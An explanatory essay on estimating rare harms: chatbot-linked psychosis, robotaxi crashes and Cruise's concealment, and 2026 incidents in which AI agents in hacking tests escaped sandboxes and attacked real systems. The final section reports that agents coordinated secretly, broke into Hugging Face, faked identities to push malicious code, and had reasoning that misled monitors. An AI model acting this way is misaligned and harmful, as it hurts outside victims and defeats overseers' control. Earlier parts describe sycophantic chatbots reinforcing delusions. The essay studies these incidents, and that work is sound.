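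Collecting more such reports doesn't remove these problems. Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026), in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, refer to 35 clinical cases and list earlier psychiatric illness, drug use and lost sleep among the common contributing factors. But the 35 "cases" in their table are publications, including a survey of 1,004 Chinese students, an article proposing a theory, and a review of 36 media stories. Some patients appear in both the press and the medical literature, so different entries may describe the same person.

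### How many first episodes to expect anyway

Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled studies from many countries and arrived at 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year, with a 95% range of 22.0 to 31.7. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If they fall ill at the same rate as the people in those studies, the expected number of coincidences in a year is

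E = 1,200,000,000 × 0.000266 × 1 ≈ 319,000

That is about 6,100 first episodes a week among ChatGPT users, even if chatbots have no effect. The estimate is rough. Psychosis often starts in early adulthood, and a user base younger than the general population would have more cases.

The chance of at least one coincident case is therefore practically 100%, and a bare report that somebody used ChatGPT and then became psychotic has a likelihood ratio of 1. Only the details can change a reader's belief. The most common detail is immersion, meaning hours of conversation every day, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose that 1 user in 1,000 is using a chatbot this intensely at any given time. Those 1.2 million people would still have about 320 first episodes a year by coincidence. The real number would probably be higher, because the illness can itself cause heavy use. People entering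 a manic episode sleep little, talk a lot and have big ideas, all of which can lead to long nights with a chatbot.

By the same arithmetic, a lot of harm could go unnoticed. The base rate is uncertain by roughly 5 per 100,000 in either direction, or 55,000 to 61,000 users a year. If chatbots caused 30,000 additional first episodes a year, total cases among users would rise by less than 10%. No psychiatrist could see that from one clinic, just as individual doctors could not see the increase in heart attacks caused by Vioxx.

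### Searching the notes of whole hospitals

Health records improve on published cases because they include patients whom nobody chose to write up. In Denmark, a group led by Østergaard searched the psychiatric notes of 53,974 patients from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested. The search found 126 patients. Two researchers read their notes and judged that those of 38 patients described possible harm from chatbot use. The possible harm mainly concerned delusions in 11 patients, suicidality or self-harm in six, and eating disorders in five. For 32 patients, the notes described uses that seemed constructive, such as companionship or learning about a diagnosis.

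The share of patients with apparent harm was 0.07%, but the researchers warned against treating it as a rate because nobody had systematically asked patients about chatbots. Only 0.23% of patients had any mention of one in their notes. If even a tenth of patients were using chatbots, doctors recorded it for about 1 user in 40. The 38 cases of apparent harm among the 126 patients whose notes mentioned chatbots also don't mean that chatbots harm three in ten users, since doctors are more likely to record a chatbot that reinforces a delusion than one used for everyday tasks. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard called the cases "the tip of the iceberg". He may be right that many cases go undetected, but the notes can't show how many there are, or how many of the 38 patients would have worsened anyway.

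His group wrote that the notes were by no means evidence of a causal effect. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, nevertheless describes harms, including suicides, to which chatbot use has "directly led". The Danish study listed suicidality and self-harm but no suicides.

A larger American search followed in October 2026. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, examined records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee from December 2022 to mid-April 2026. Of 215,712 patients in mental health care, 73 had both a diagnosis of psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI in their notes. Chatbot use had worsened the psychosis in 28 of them, or 0.013% of all the mental health patients.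 Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and the other 17 had used a chatbot for ordinary purposes.

Among the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened, the researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3. In 6 it had become the subject of the delusions, as radio and television did for earlier generations, and 1 fit none of these groups. The raters worked from doctors' notes, not chat logs, so they counted symptoms as amplified when a doctor had written something suggesting that the chatbot had made things worse. They initially disagreed about which of the three groups one in seven patients belonged to.

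Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 ordinary users. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable to chatbots in the early phase of psychosis. That may be true, but doctors also ask more about what changed in a patient's life when it is a first episode, and a chatbot is an obvious answer. A patient with 20 years of schizophrenia already has a diagnosis that explains the symptoms, and has many more routine appointments at which to mention everyday chatbot use, such as asking for a recipe. Both patterns would produce the same gap even if first-episode patients were no more vulnerable.

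Patients with a first psychotic episode weren't necessarily well before it, either. Sixteen of the 28 patients had previously been in a psychiatric hospital, so at least 5 of the 17 first-episode patients had a history of serious psychiatric trouble.

The Vanderbilt search was not an independent test of the doctors' suspicion, because it probably counted some of the patients who had prompted it. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that clinicians there searched the records after noticing a rise in patients with AI-related delusions. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* mentions one Vanderbilt psychologist who saw seven patients in a single year whose delusions had escalated after sustained conversations with AI. If those seven are in the study, one clinician saw a quarter of all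 the cases found in more than three years of notes, which would suggest that most of the psychologist's colleagues weren't asking patients about AI use.

### Did GPT-4o cause a rise?

Twenty-four of the 28 Vanderbilt cases date from after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. OpenAI has acknowledged that this model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Bergson and colleagues note the timing but say their study design cannot establish cause.

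The period after the release makes up 57% of the study, so a constant number of cases per month would have put 16 of the 28 there. But chatbot use grew greatly, with ChatGPT going from an estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023 to more than 800 million weekly users by late 2025. If average use was five times higher after May 2024 than before, the expected number of later cases is 24, which is what the researchers found. A threefold rise would give 22. Growth alone could therefore explain the timing, although the timing is also compatible with a worse model.

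Growing awareness would also increase the number of recorded cases. By 2025 psychiatrists had read about chatbots and delusions in the newspapers, and Østergaard attributes part of the Danish increase to staff knowing more about the technology, which is a form of stimulated reporting in hospital notes. A better test of GPT-4o would compare patients who used it with patients who used other models in the same months, but the study identifies ChatGPT as the product in only 15 of the 28 cases and doesn't break them down by model.

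### OpenAI's 0.07%

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated from the company's own traffic that around 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Shah and Morrin calculate that the first figure amounts to 560,000 people. Bergson and colleagues write that their own figure of 0.013% "converges" with this evidence, but it measures something different from OpenAI's figures.

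| | What was counted | Among whom | Over what time | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish records | Possible psychiatric harm of any kind from chatbot use | 53,974 psychiatric patients | 33 months | 0.07% |
| Bergson and colleagues | Psychosis that chatbot use had worsened | 215,712 patients in mental health care | 40 months | 0.013% |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause | All weekly users | One week | 0.07% |

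The Vanderbilt figure is a share of patients, so its resemblance to OpenAI's share of messages is a coincidence. It is one-fifth of OpenAI's share of users and covers 40 months rather than one week. Spread evenly, the 28 cases come to about one every six weeks, a weekly rate nearly 1,000 times lower than OpenAI's. Even these weekly rates aren't fairly comparable, because the same user can show signs week after week, while the hospital counts each patient once. The Danish share exactly matches OpenAI's 0.07%, which is also a coincidence.

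OpenAI's number also isn't a count of people whom ChatGPT has harmed. At the base rate, only about 4,100 of 800 million users would develop a new psychotic disorder each week, so most of the 560,000 must be something else. Some will have long-standing illnesses. Others may have had milder experiences, such as a passing suspicion of being watched. Studies find about 2 new cases of such experiences per 100 people a year, nearly 90 times the rate for disorders. At that rate, 800 million people would have some 350,000 new cases a week with no chatbot involved.

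Many of these flags may be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that its detection method has to tolerate some, and compares it to testing for a rare disease. If the method wrongly flagged 1 healthy user in 2,000, those errors alone would account for 0.05 percentage points of the 0.07%. The company has not published how often its flags are wrong. The choice of definition matters as much. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by comparing OpenAI's 0.01% of messages with a survey in which 72% of teenagers had used chatbots as "companions".

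### Chat logs and experiments

The largest published collection of logs from affected users shows clearly what chatbots can write to someone with delusions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers 19 people and, by Abesadze and colleagues' count, 391,562 messages. The researchers recruited volunteers through a survey, word of mouth, journalists and the Human Line Project, a support group for people emotionally harmed by AI. They excluded logs without evidence of delusions, which was reasonable for a study of how such conversations develop. But this means that everyone in the sample showed signs of delusions, and nobody knows how many people received equally flattering replies and were unaffected.

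Besides reading a log, researchers can do a re-run, putting an AI model back into the recorded situation to see how it responds. *DelusionEval* (2026) does this with transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals. The researchers cut the transcripts into 589 conversation histories, gave them to current chatbots, and checked the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour, comparing them with the replies the users had originally received. Current chatbots still showed behaviours characteristic of the spirals. This is compatible with OpenAI's earlier report that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable answers in difficult mental health conversations by 65%, since a large reduction can still leave many bad answers.

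Re-runs give good evidence about the chatbots but very little about the patients, because each history contains messages that a person wrote in response to an older model. If that person had received a different reply on the second evening, the conversation might have ended there, and a re-run can't show what would have happened next.

Randomised experiments have tested part of the proposed mechanism in ordinary users. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, one of them lasting three weeks. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their interactions with people. This makes it plausible that chatbots can draw people away from friends who would contradict them, which is one step in the proposed mechanism. The experiments were too small and too short to measure any effect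 on psychosis itself. Even if all 3,075 people had taken part for the full three weeks, only 0.05 first episodes would be expected among them at the base rate.

### What would settle the cause

A trial that measured psychosis directly would need about 85,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk. For the same chance of detecting a 20% increase, it would need about 1.6 million in each group. No university could run a trial that large, and assigning people to a chatbot suspected of making them ill would be hard to defend.

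Starting with the patients is far cheaper, and it is how researchers confirmed that diethylstilbestrol caused a rare cancer. Psychiatrists could ask for the chat histories of everyone with a first episode of psychosis and of healthy people of similar age and background. If 5% of the healthy group had used a chatbot intensely in the months before, and such use tripled the risk, about 14% of the patients would have done so. About 180 people in each group would usually be enough to detect that difference, and a few large hospitals could recruit that many patients. Bergson and colleagues call for prospective studies with chat logs.

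The hard part would be showing whether the illness or the heavy chatbot use came first. The logs are dated, so researchers could look for the earliest odd belief in the patient's messages and check whether heavy use and flattering replies preceded it. Relatives, smartwatches and work records could help date the first change in sleep or behaviour. If heavy use usually began after those changes, it would look more like a symptom than a cause, though it could still have made the illness worse.

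Chatbot companies often release a new model in stages, so they could avoid the problem of reverse causation by giving a model that contradicts delusional beliefs to a randomly chosen half of users first. Users' mental state would then have no effect on which model they got, and nobody would receive anything worse than the existing product. If the other half got the new model four weeks later, about 1.1 million users in each half would be enough to detect a doubled risk, and OpenAI has a thousand times that many.

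Counting who became ill would be difficult. If the company relied on its own flags, a chatbot that contradicted deluded users might drive them to a competitor, reducing the number of flags without reducing illness. Hospital diagnoses would avoid this problem, but users would have to let researchers link their accounts to their medical records, and people inclined to paranoia may be the least willing to agree.

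## Robotaxi crashes: single accidents with miles to compare them with

Nobody knows how many hours vulnerable people spend talking to chatbots, which is one reason the published cases of psychosis can't be used to calculate a rate. Companies that run robotaxis (self-driving taxis), by contrast, log every mile, and US rules make them report crashes, including minor scrapes, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Anyone can therefore divide crashes by miles and compare the result with the record of human drivers. But some of the most useful findings about self-driving cars have come from single accidents.

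### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if it made a mistake.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded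 its record of where she had been, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or move along the next lane.

The software detected that she was in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently for no reason. After that second, the car was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it was too late, so the car sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown before hitting her at 39 mph.

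The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds. NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, because an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. It listed four contributing causes: Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, Herzberg's crossing where she did, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

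Uber had also removed other safeguards. Its software switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever the car drove itself. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The autumn before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators per car from two to one. It had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in under a year, but usually checked the cabin video only after someone reported a problem.

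Uber also re-ran the crash with software from September 2018. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Because Uber had designed the fix with this accident in mind, the result is weak evidence about other accidents, but it supports the NTSB's account of what went wrong in this one.

Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, so they had probably been compensating for the software's weakness. Someone who knew only the mileage and the death could not have found that weakness or known what to repair.

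### One death in about 3 million miles

Uber's cars had driven about 3 million miles by then, according to Streetsblog USA's *Car Companies Failed at Regulating Themselves* (2018), and human drivers had one death per 86 million miles, or about 1.2 per 100 million. Uber's single death gives a rate of 33 per 100 million miles, nearly 30 times as high. But one death is compatible with an expected number anywhere from 0.025 to 5.57, so Uber's true rate could have been anywhere from about 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly better than human drivers, to about 186, roughly 160 times worse.

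The mileage was also uncertain, and Reason's *Uber Self-Driving Car Hits and Kills Pedestrian in Arizona* puts it between 2 and 3 million. At 2 million, the interval runs from 1.3 to 279 and no longer includes the human rate. So whether the crash showed, by the usual statistical standard, that Uber's cars were deadlier than human drivers depends on which mileage estimate is right.

The death was still evidence against Uber. If its cars had been as safe as human drivers, the chance of at least one death in 3 million miles would have been about 3.5%. If they had been ten times as deadly as human drivers, exactly one death would have been about seven times as likely as it would have been with equally safe cars.

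That calculation singles out Uber because its car was the one that killed somebody. All the companies testing self-driving cars had together driven about 15 million miles. At the death rate of human drivers, the chance of at least one death over that distance was 16%. Daniel Malarkey of the Sightline Institute, quoted in Streetsblog USA, gave 16% as the chance that self-driving cars were as safe as human drivers, and concluded that the chance they were less safe was more than four in five. This is a mistake, because 16% is the chance of a death if the cars were as safe as human drivers. Finding the chance that they were as safe requires Bayes' rule and an estimate of how safe they seemed before the crash.

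Pooling the companies also assumes that their cars were alike. Streetsblog USA cites a New York Times report that Waymo's cars averaged about 5,600 miles between interventions by the human driver, while Uber's averaged 13. At that rate, an Uber operator would have stepped in nearly once per loop of the 11.2-mile Tempe route. Companies may define interventions differently, but probably not by enough to explain a 400-fold gap. Over 3 million miles, Uber would have had about 230,000 interventions to learn from before anyone died.

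Uber also had a more direct warning. The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019) reports that Robbie Miller, an operations manager, emailed executives five days before the crash to say that the test cars had collisions "every 15,000 miles" and that operators needed better training. At that rate, 3 million miles would have produced 200 collisions. The NTSB found only 37 crashes and incidents in Uber's records of self-driving between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit Uber's. Miller may have counted smaller scrapes or manual driving, but he was right that operators needed better training.

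### How many miles are enough

Two years before the Tempe crash, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would need to travel to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. *Driving to Safety* begins with a fleet that never kills anyone, and its calculation amounts to the rule of three in reverse. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and 3 divided by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

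Showing that the rate is probably no higher than the human one is much easier than measuring it. If the cars' death rate were similar to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars' safety by test-driving them before release.

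Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, some of them with nobody in the car. At the rate of more than 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported earlier, the total would have passed 275 million in early July.

Reaching RAND's figure shows human-level safety only if nobody has died, including in crashes someone else caused. After one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and after two, to about 580 million. Waymo's published totals combine deaths with serious injuries, and the company acknowledges it hasn't driven far enough to test for deaths separately. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven.

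The calculation also treats every mile as equally risky, but Waymo keeps changing its software, and its total includes miles that older versions drove. If a new version were more dangerous, hundreds of millions of safe miles from older versions could hide this for a long time.

### Waymo against human drivers

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers need far fewer miles to compare injury rates. Kusano and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, published a peer-reviewed comparison in 2025 that covered 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo, it found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, than human drivers would have had. The company has since applied the same method to all its miles up to June 2026. The table gives some of the results. The first three rows of counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo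 publishes.

| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury in a rear-end crash | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Chance alone can't explain these gaps. Three serious crashes are compatible with an expected number of up to about 8.8, which would still be 85% fewer than the human total of 58. It is harder to tell whether 58 is the right number to compare with.

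Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police reports and mileage data for the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, or 1.9 per million miles, but these involved 10.5 million vehicles, or 3.3 per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing its rate with 1.9 would make its cars look nearly twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

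Many people never report their crashes to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and raises its figure for human drivers accordingly. This national estimate may be wrong for particular cities, but removing the adjustment would only reduce Waymo's advantage on injuries from 82% to about 74%.

A stronger objection is that the human average includes drunk, distracted and exhausted drivers in old cars, while a passenger might want to compare Waymo with a sober taxi driver in a new one. Nobody has good data on how far sober people drive. Kalra and Paddock cite figures that alcohol, distraction and fatigue play a part in 41%, 10% and 2.5% of fatal crashes. If the same shares applied to serious injuries, removing all those crashes from the human total would still leave 27, against Waymo's three. This adjustment deliberately favors the human drivers, because it subtracts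 some crashes more than once when they involve several of these factors, and because it keeps the impaired drivers' miles in the comparison. To account for newer cars, Waymo cites a study it carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, covering insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. One gap is that Waymo classifies a crash as serious only if it can obtain a police report confirming this, and marks the rest as unknown. The true number of serious crashes may therefore be above three, but even nine would be 84% below the human figure. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as when another driver swerves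 to avoid it and hits a wall. The police data also omit vehicles that cause crashes without being touched, so the omission would favor Waymo only if its cars caused such crashes more often than human drivers do.

Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) remains skeptical that robotaxis are safer. That doubt is reasonable for deaths and for driving on freeways or in snow, where Waymo has too little data, but it is hard to defend for injuries on the city streets where its cars have driven most.

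### School buses and closed lanes

Crash totals can't reveal a dangerous pattern of driving that hasn't yet caused a crash. In 2025, witnesses and cameras in Atlanta and Austin caught Waymo cars driving past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. US drivers must not do this because children may be crossing. That December, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars for a software fix and told regulators that no collisions had occurred.

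In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was in place on all its cars. These later incidents show that the fix didn't end the problem, but it may still have made a difference. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars drove roughly 200 million miles in the year after the fix, compared with only about 140 million in all the years before it, so most violations would have come after the fix even if the rate hadn't changed. People were also watching for violations by then, so a larger share probably reached the regulator. Waymo could better test whether the fix helped by re-running the recorded approaches to school buses with the old and new software.

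Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, so these incidents alone don't prove that Waymo's cars are worse at this than people. But a fault in Waymo's software can recur in any of its cars, whereas a person who makes the mistake is one driver among millions. If one of Waymo's cars had hit a child, its count of pedestrian injury crashes would have risen from seven to eight, and its advantage over human drivers would have fallen by about one percentage point. Parents and regulators would rightly have cared far more about a known fault that Waymo had said it had fixed than such a small change would suggest.

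Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, where its cars have had other trouble. In November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred them from the state's freeways and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that three of the cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame, and another had tried to get past a police car controlling traffic. Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they might enter closed freeway lanes or fail to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) counts 11 entries into closed lanes.

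Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault, but the DMV had good reason to act on so few events. A car driving at high speed into a lane where people are working could kill several of them, and barring Waymo from freeways still let it operate on the streets where the evidence for its safety is strong.

### What Cruise left out

All these comparisons depend on crash reports that the companies write themselves. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, gave regulators an incomplete account of one crash, and the consequences were far greater than those of most crashes.

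On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car then pulled forward, dragging her underneath it for 20 feet at up to 7 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. She survived with serious injuries. Bloomberg notes that a human driver would probably have stopped.

The human driver had caused the first collision, so the dragging was the most important evidence about Cruise's software. Cruise's staff did not mention it when they met regulators the next morning. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that the staff had intended to play the full video at such meetings, but connection problems had sometimes prevented this. Fortune (2024) reports that they preferred to let the video "speak for itself" rather than say that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise also gave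 journalists an incomplete video because it was fixated on blaming the human driver. The DMV goes further and says Cruise originally withheld the part of the video that showed the dragging.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped its driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive resigned. The US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations, according to Michigan Public (2024). Cruise paid the woman roughly $10 million in a settlement, and California fined the company for being less than truthful. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

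The concealment probably did Cruise more damage than the crash. Cruise might have lost its permits for a while over the crash alone, because a car that drives on with a person trapped underneath has a fault that the rest of the fleet may share. Arizona had suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death. But Cruise's fine was for the concealment. Uber, which had given NTSB a comprehensive set of data, was testing again nine months after its car killed Herzberg, though only at low speed on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Cruise's car injured a woman whom another driver had hit first, and the company never regained its position. General Motors may also have had business reasons for closing it 14 months after the crash.

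Regulators were right to treat the concealment as a safety matter. If they had believed Cruise's first account, they would have attributed the crash to a human driver, and Cruise's cars would have kept driving with the same software. Regulators would also have had less reason to question the company's other crash reports, which anyone calculating its crash rate would have had to use.

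## AI agents that attacked real systems during tests in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies had to report that their own models had attacked other people's computers during safety tests. Some of the victims didn't know until the companies searched their records and told them. A company's account of its own incident can be incomplete. Cruise, for example, lost its permits after leaving the worst part of a crash out of its account.

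These tests measure how well a model can hack. They use an AI agent, which is a model that works through a long task by itself. Testers give the agent a made-up company to attack and a hidden piece of data to find. They switch off the safeguards that stop customers from using the model for hacking, to find out the most it can do. The agent should never interact with a real target.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

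On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to a technical report OpenAI published the following month, the agents reached the public internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. They had inferred that the site might hold solutions to their exercises. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

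Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then investigated on site for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days on a message board they had no permission to create. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents were involved.

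The actions of these 700 agents were not independent, because the agents were copies of two models and passed each other tools and stolen login details, so one agent's discovery became available to all the others. Their number therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents attack real systems, just as 700 patients injured by one contaminated batch of medicine can't be used to estimate how often factories contaminate medicine. One could also calculate a rate of 58% from the explainer website *The Hugging Face Incident*, which has data on 1,206 agents, about 700 of which showed evidence of taking part in the attack. That rate can't be used this way either, because OpenAI tested thousands of agents, and these 1,206 are the ones already known to have been involved somehow.

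The same website reports that at least 20 agents asked themselves whether they should take part in the attack or in other cheating, but METR found none that tried to warn a human. By the rule of three, no warnings from 1,206 agents would put the true rate below about 1 in 400, but the rule assumes independent runs, and these agents were reading each other's messages.

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks. Agents in training began leaving each other notes in May, and around 26 May an internal team noticed this and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the message board but decided the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. Staff closed the routes they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents found another way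 out the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The decision of 27 June is hard to judge because OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts came to nothing. The evidence of 5 July was much clearer, but even then, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. One of the company's teams had seen the board in use almost six weeks earlier, so this was under-reporting within OpenAI.

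### One report leads to others

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began a look-back review, which is a search of past records, started by one incident, for others like it. By the next day it had found three incidents, in six of the 141,006 runs it searched first. One was the malicious package on PyPI. In another, agents in four runs of the same exercise attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's systems after its intended target had shut down. When Anthropic published its findings, it had reached two of the three victims, and neither had detected anything.

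Anthropic's search had missed some transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering records for METR. They contained a fourth incident, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had caused in January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

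The wider search is good evidence that Anthropic's records contain few other incidents of this kind. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds, because Anthropic already knew about the four incidents when it designed the search. An AI model that reads transcripts can also be misled by false claims in them. When Anthropic tried one of its monitors on the PyPI incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. The wider search did find the PyPI incident, so those claims did not prevent detection.

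The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found an incident in its own tests that same week. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the PyPI package, took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The code was never added to the project, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that the 19 actions came from "a few connected behaviors", so the number of runs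 is the better count.

Nine of those runs were among the 43 that AISI did with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other was among the 79 runs with other models. If every model had been equally likely to do this and had faced similar exercises, the chance of Mythos 5 accounting for at least nine of the ten would be about 1 in 3,000.

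When an organization reviews its records because of an incident in them, the rate it finds is slightly inflated, since that incident is certain to be counted. Without the run that prompted its review, AISI's rate is 9 in 121, or 7% instead of 8%. Anthropic's first figure doesn't have this problem, because another company's incident prompted its search.

OpenAI later reported that the testing firm Irregular, which had also built the environments in Anthropic's incidents, had found an OpenAI model breaking into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), an investigation by AISI staff, also cites incidents with models from Meta and Google. None of these incidents had been in the news before July, but several had by September. Much of that rise was stimulated reporting, since Anthropic's incidents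 had taken place as early as January and April and were found only because someone looked. More capable models may also have made such incidents more frequent, but the disclosure dates can't show that.

### Why there is no single rate

The table lists six measures of how often these models do harm. The first four are based on events on real systems, and the last two on simulations.

| Where the cases arose | What counted as a case | How often |
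|---|---|---|
| 481 million Anthropic transcripts of many kinds | Break-in to a real system | 7 runs (1 in 69 million) |
| 141,006 Anthropic test runs with possible internet access | Break-in to a real system | 6 runs (1 in 23,500) |
| 122 AISI runs with several models, internet switched on | Unsanctioned action on the live internet | 10 runs (8%) |
| The 43 of those runs that used Mythos 5 | Unsanctioned action on the live internet | 9 runs (21%) |
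| AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 | Attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 60% of runs |
| Anthropic's simulated replica of the incidents, Mythos 5 | At least one severely harmful act | 82% of 150 runs |

Part of the difference comes from what counted as a case, since faking an identity is enough for the last row but not for the first. Most of it comes from which runs are in the denominator. The overall rate is the share of runs that put a model in a dangerous situation, multiplied by the chance that the model does harm in one. Every run in Anthropic's replica was dangerous by design, because the exercise had no solution within its stated limits and the model could reach a realistic internet. Hardly any of the 481 million transcripts involved such a situation.

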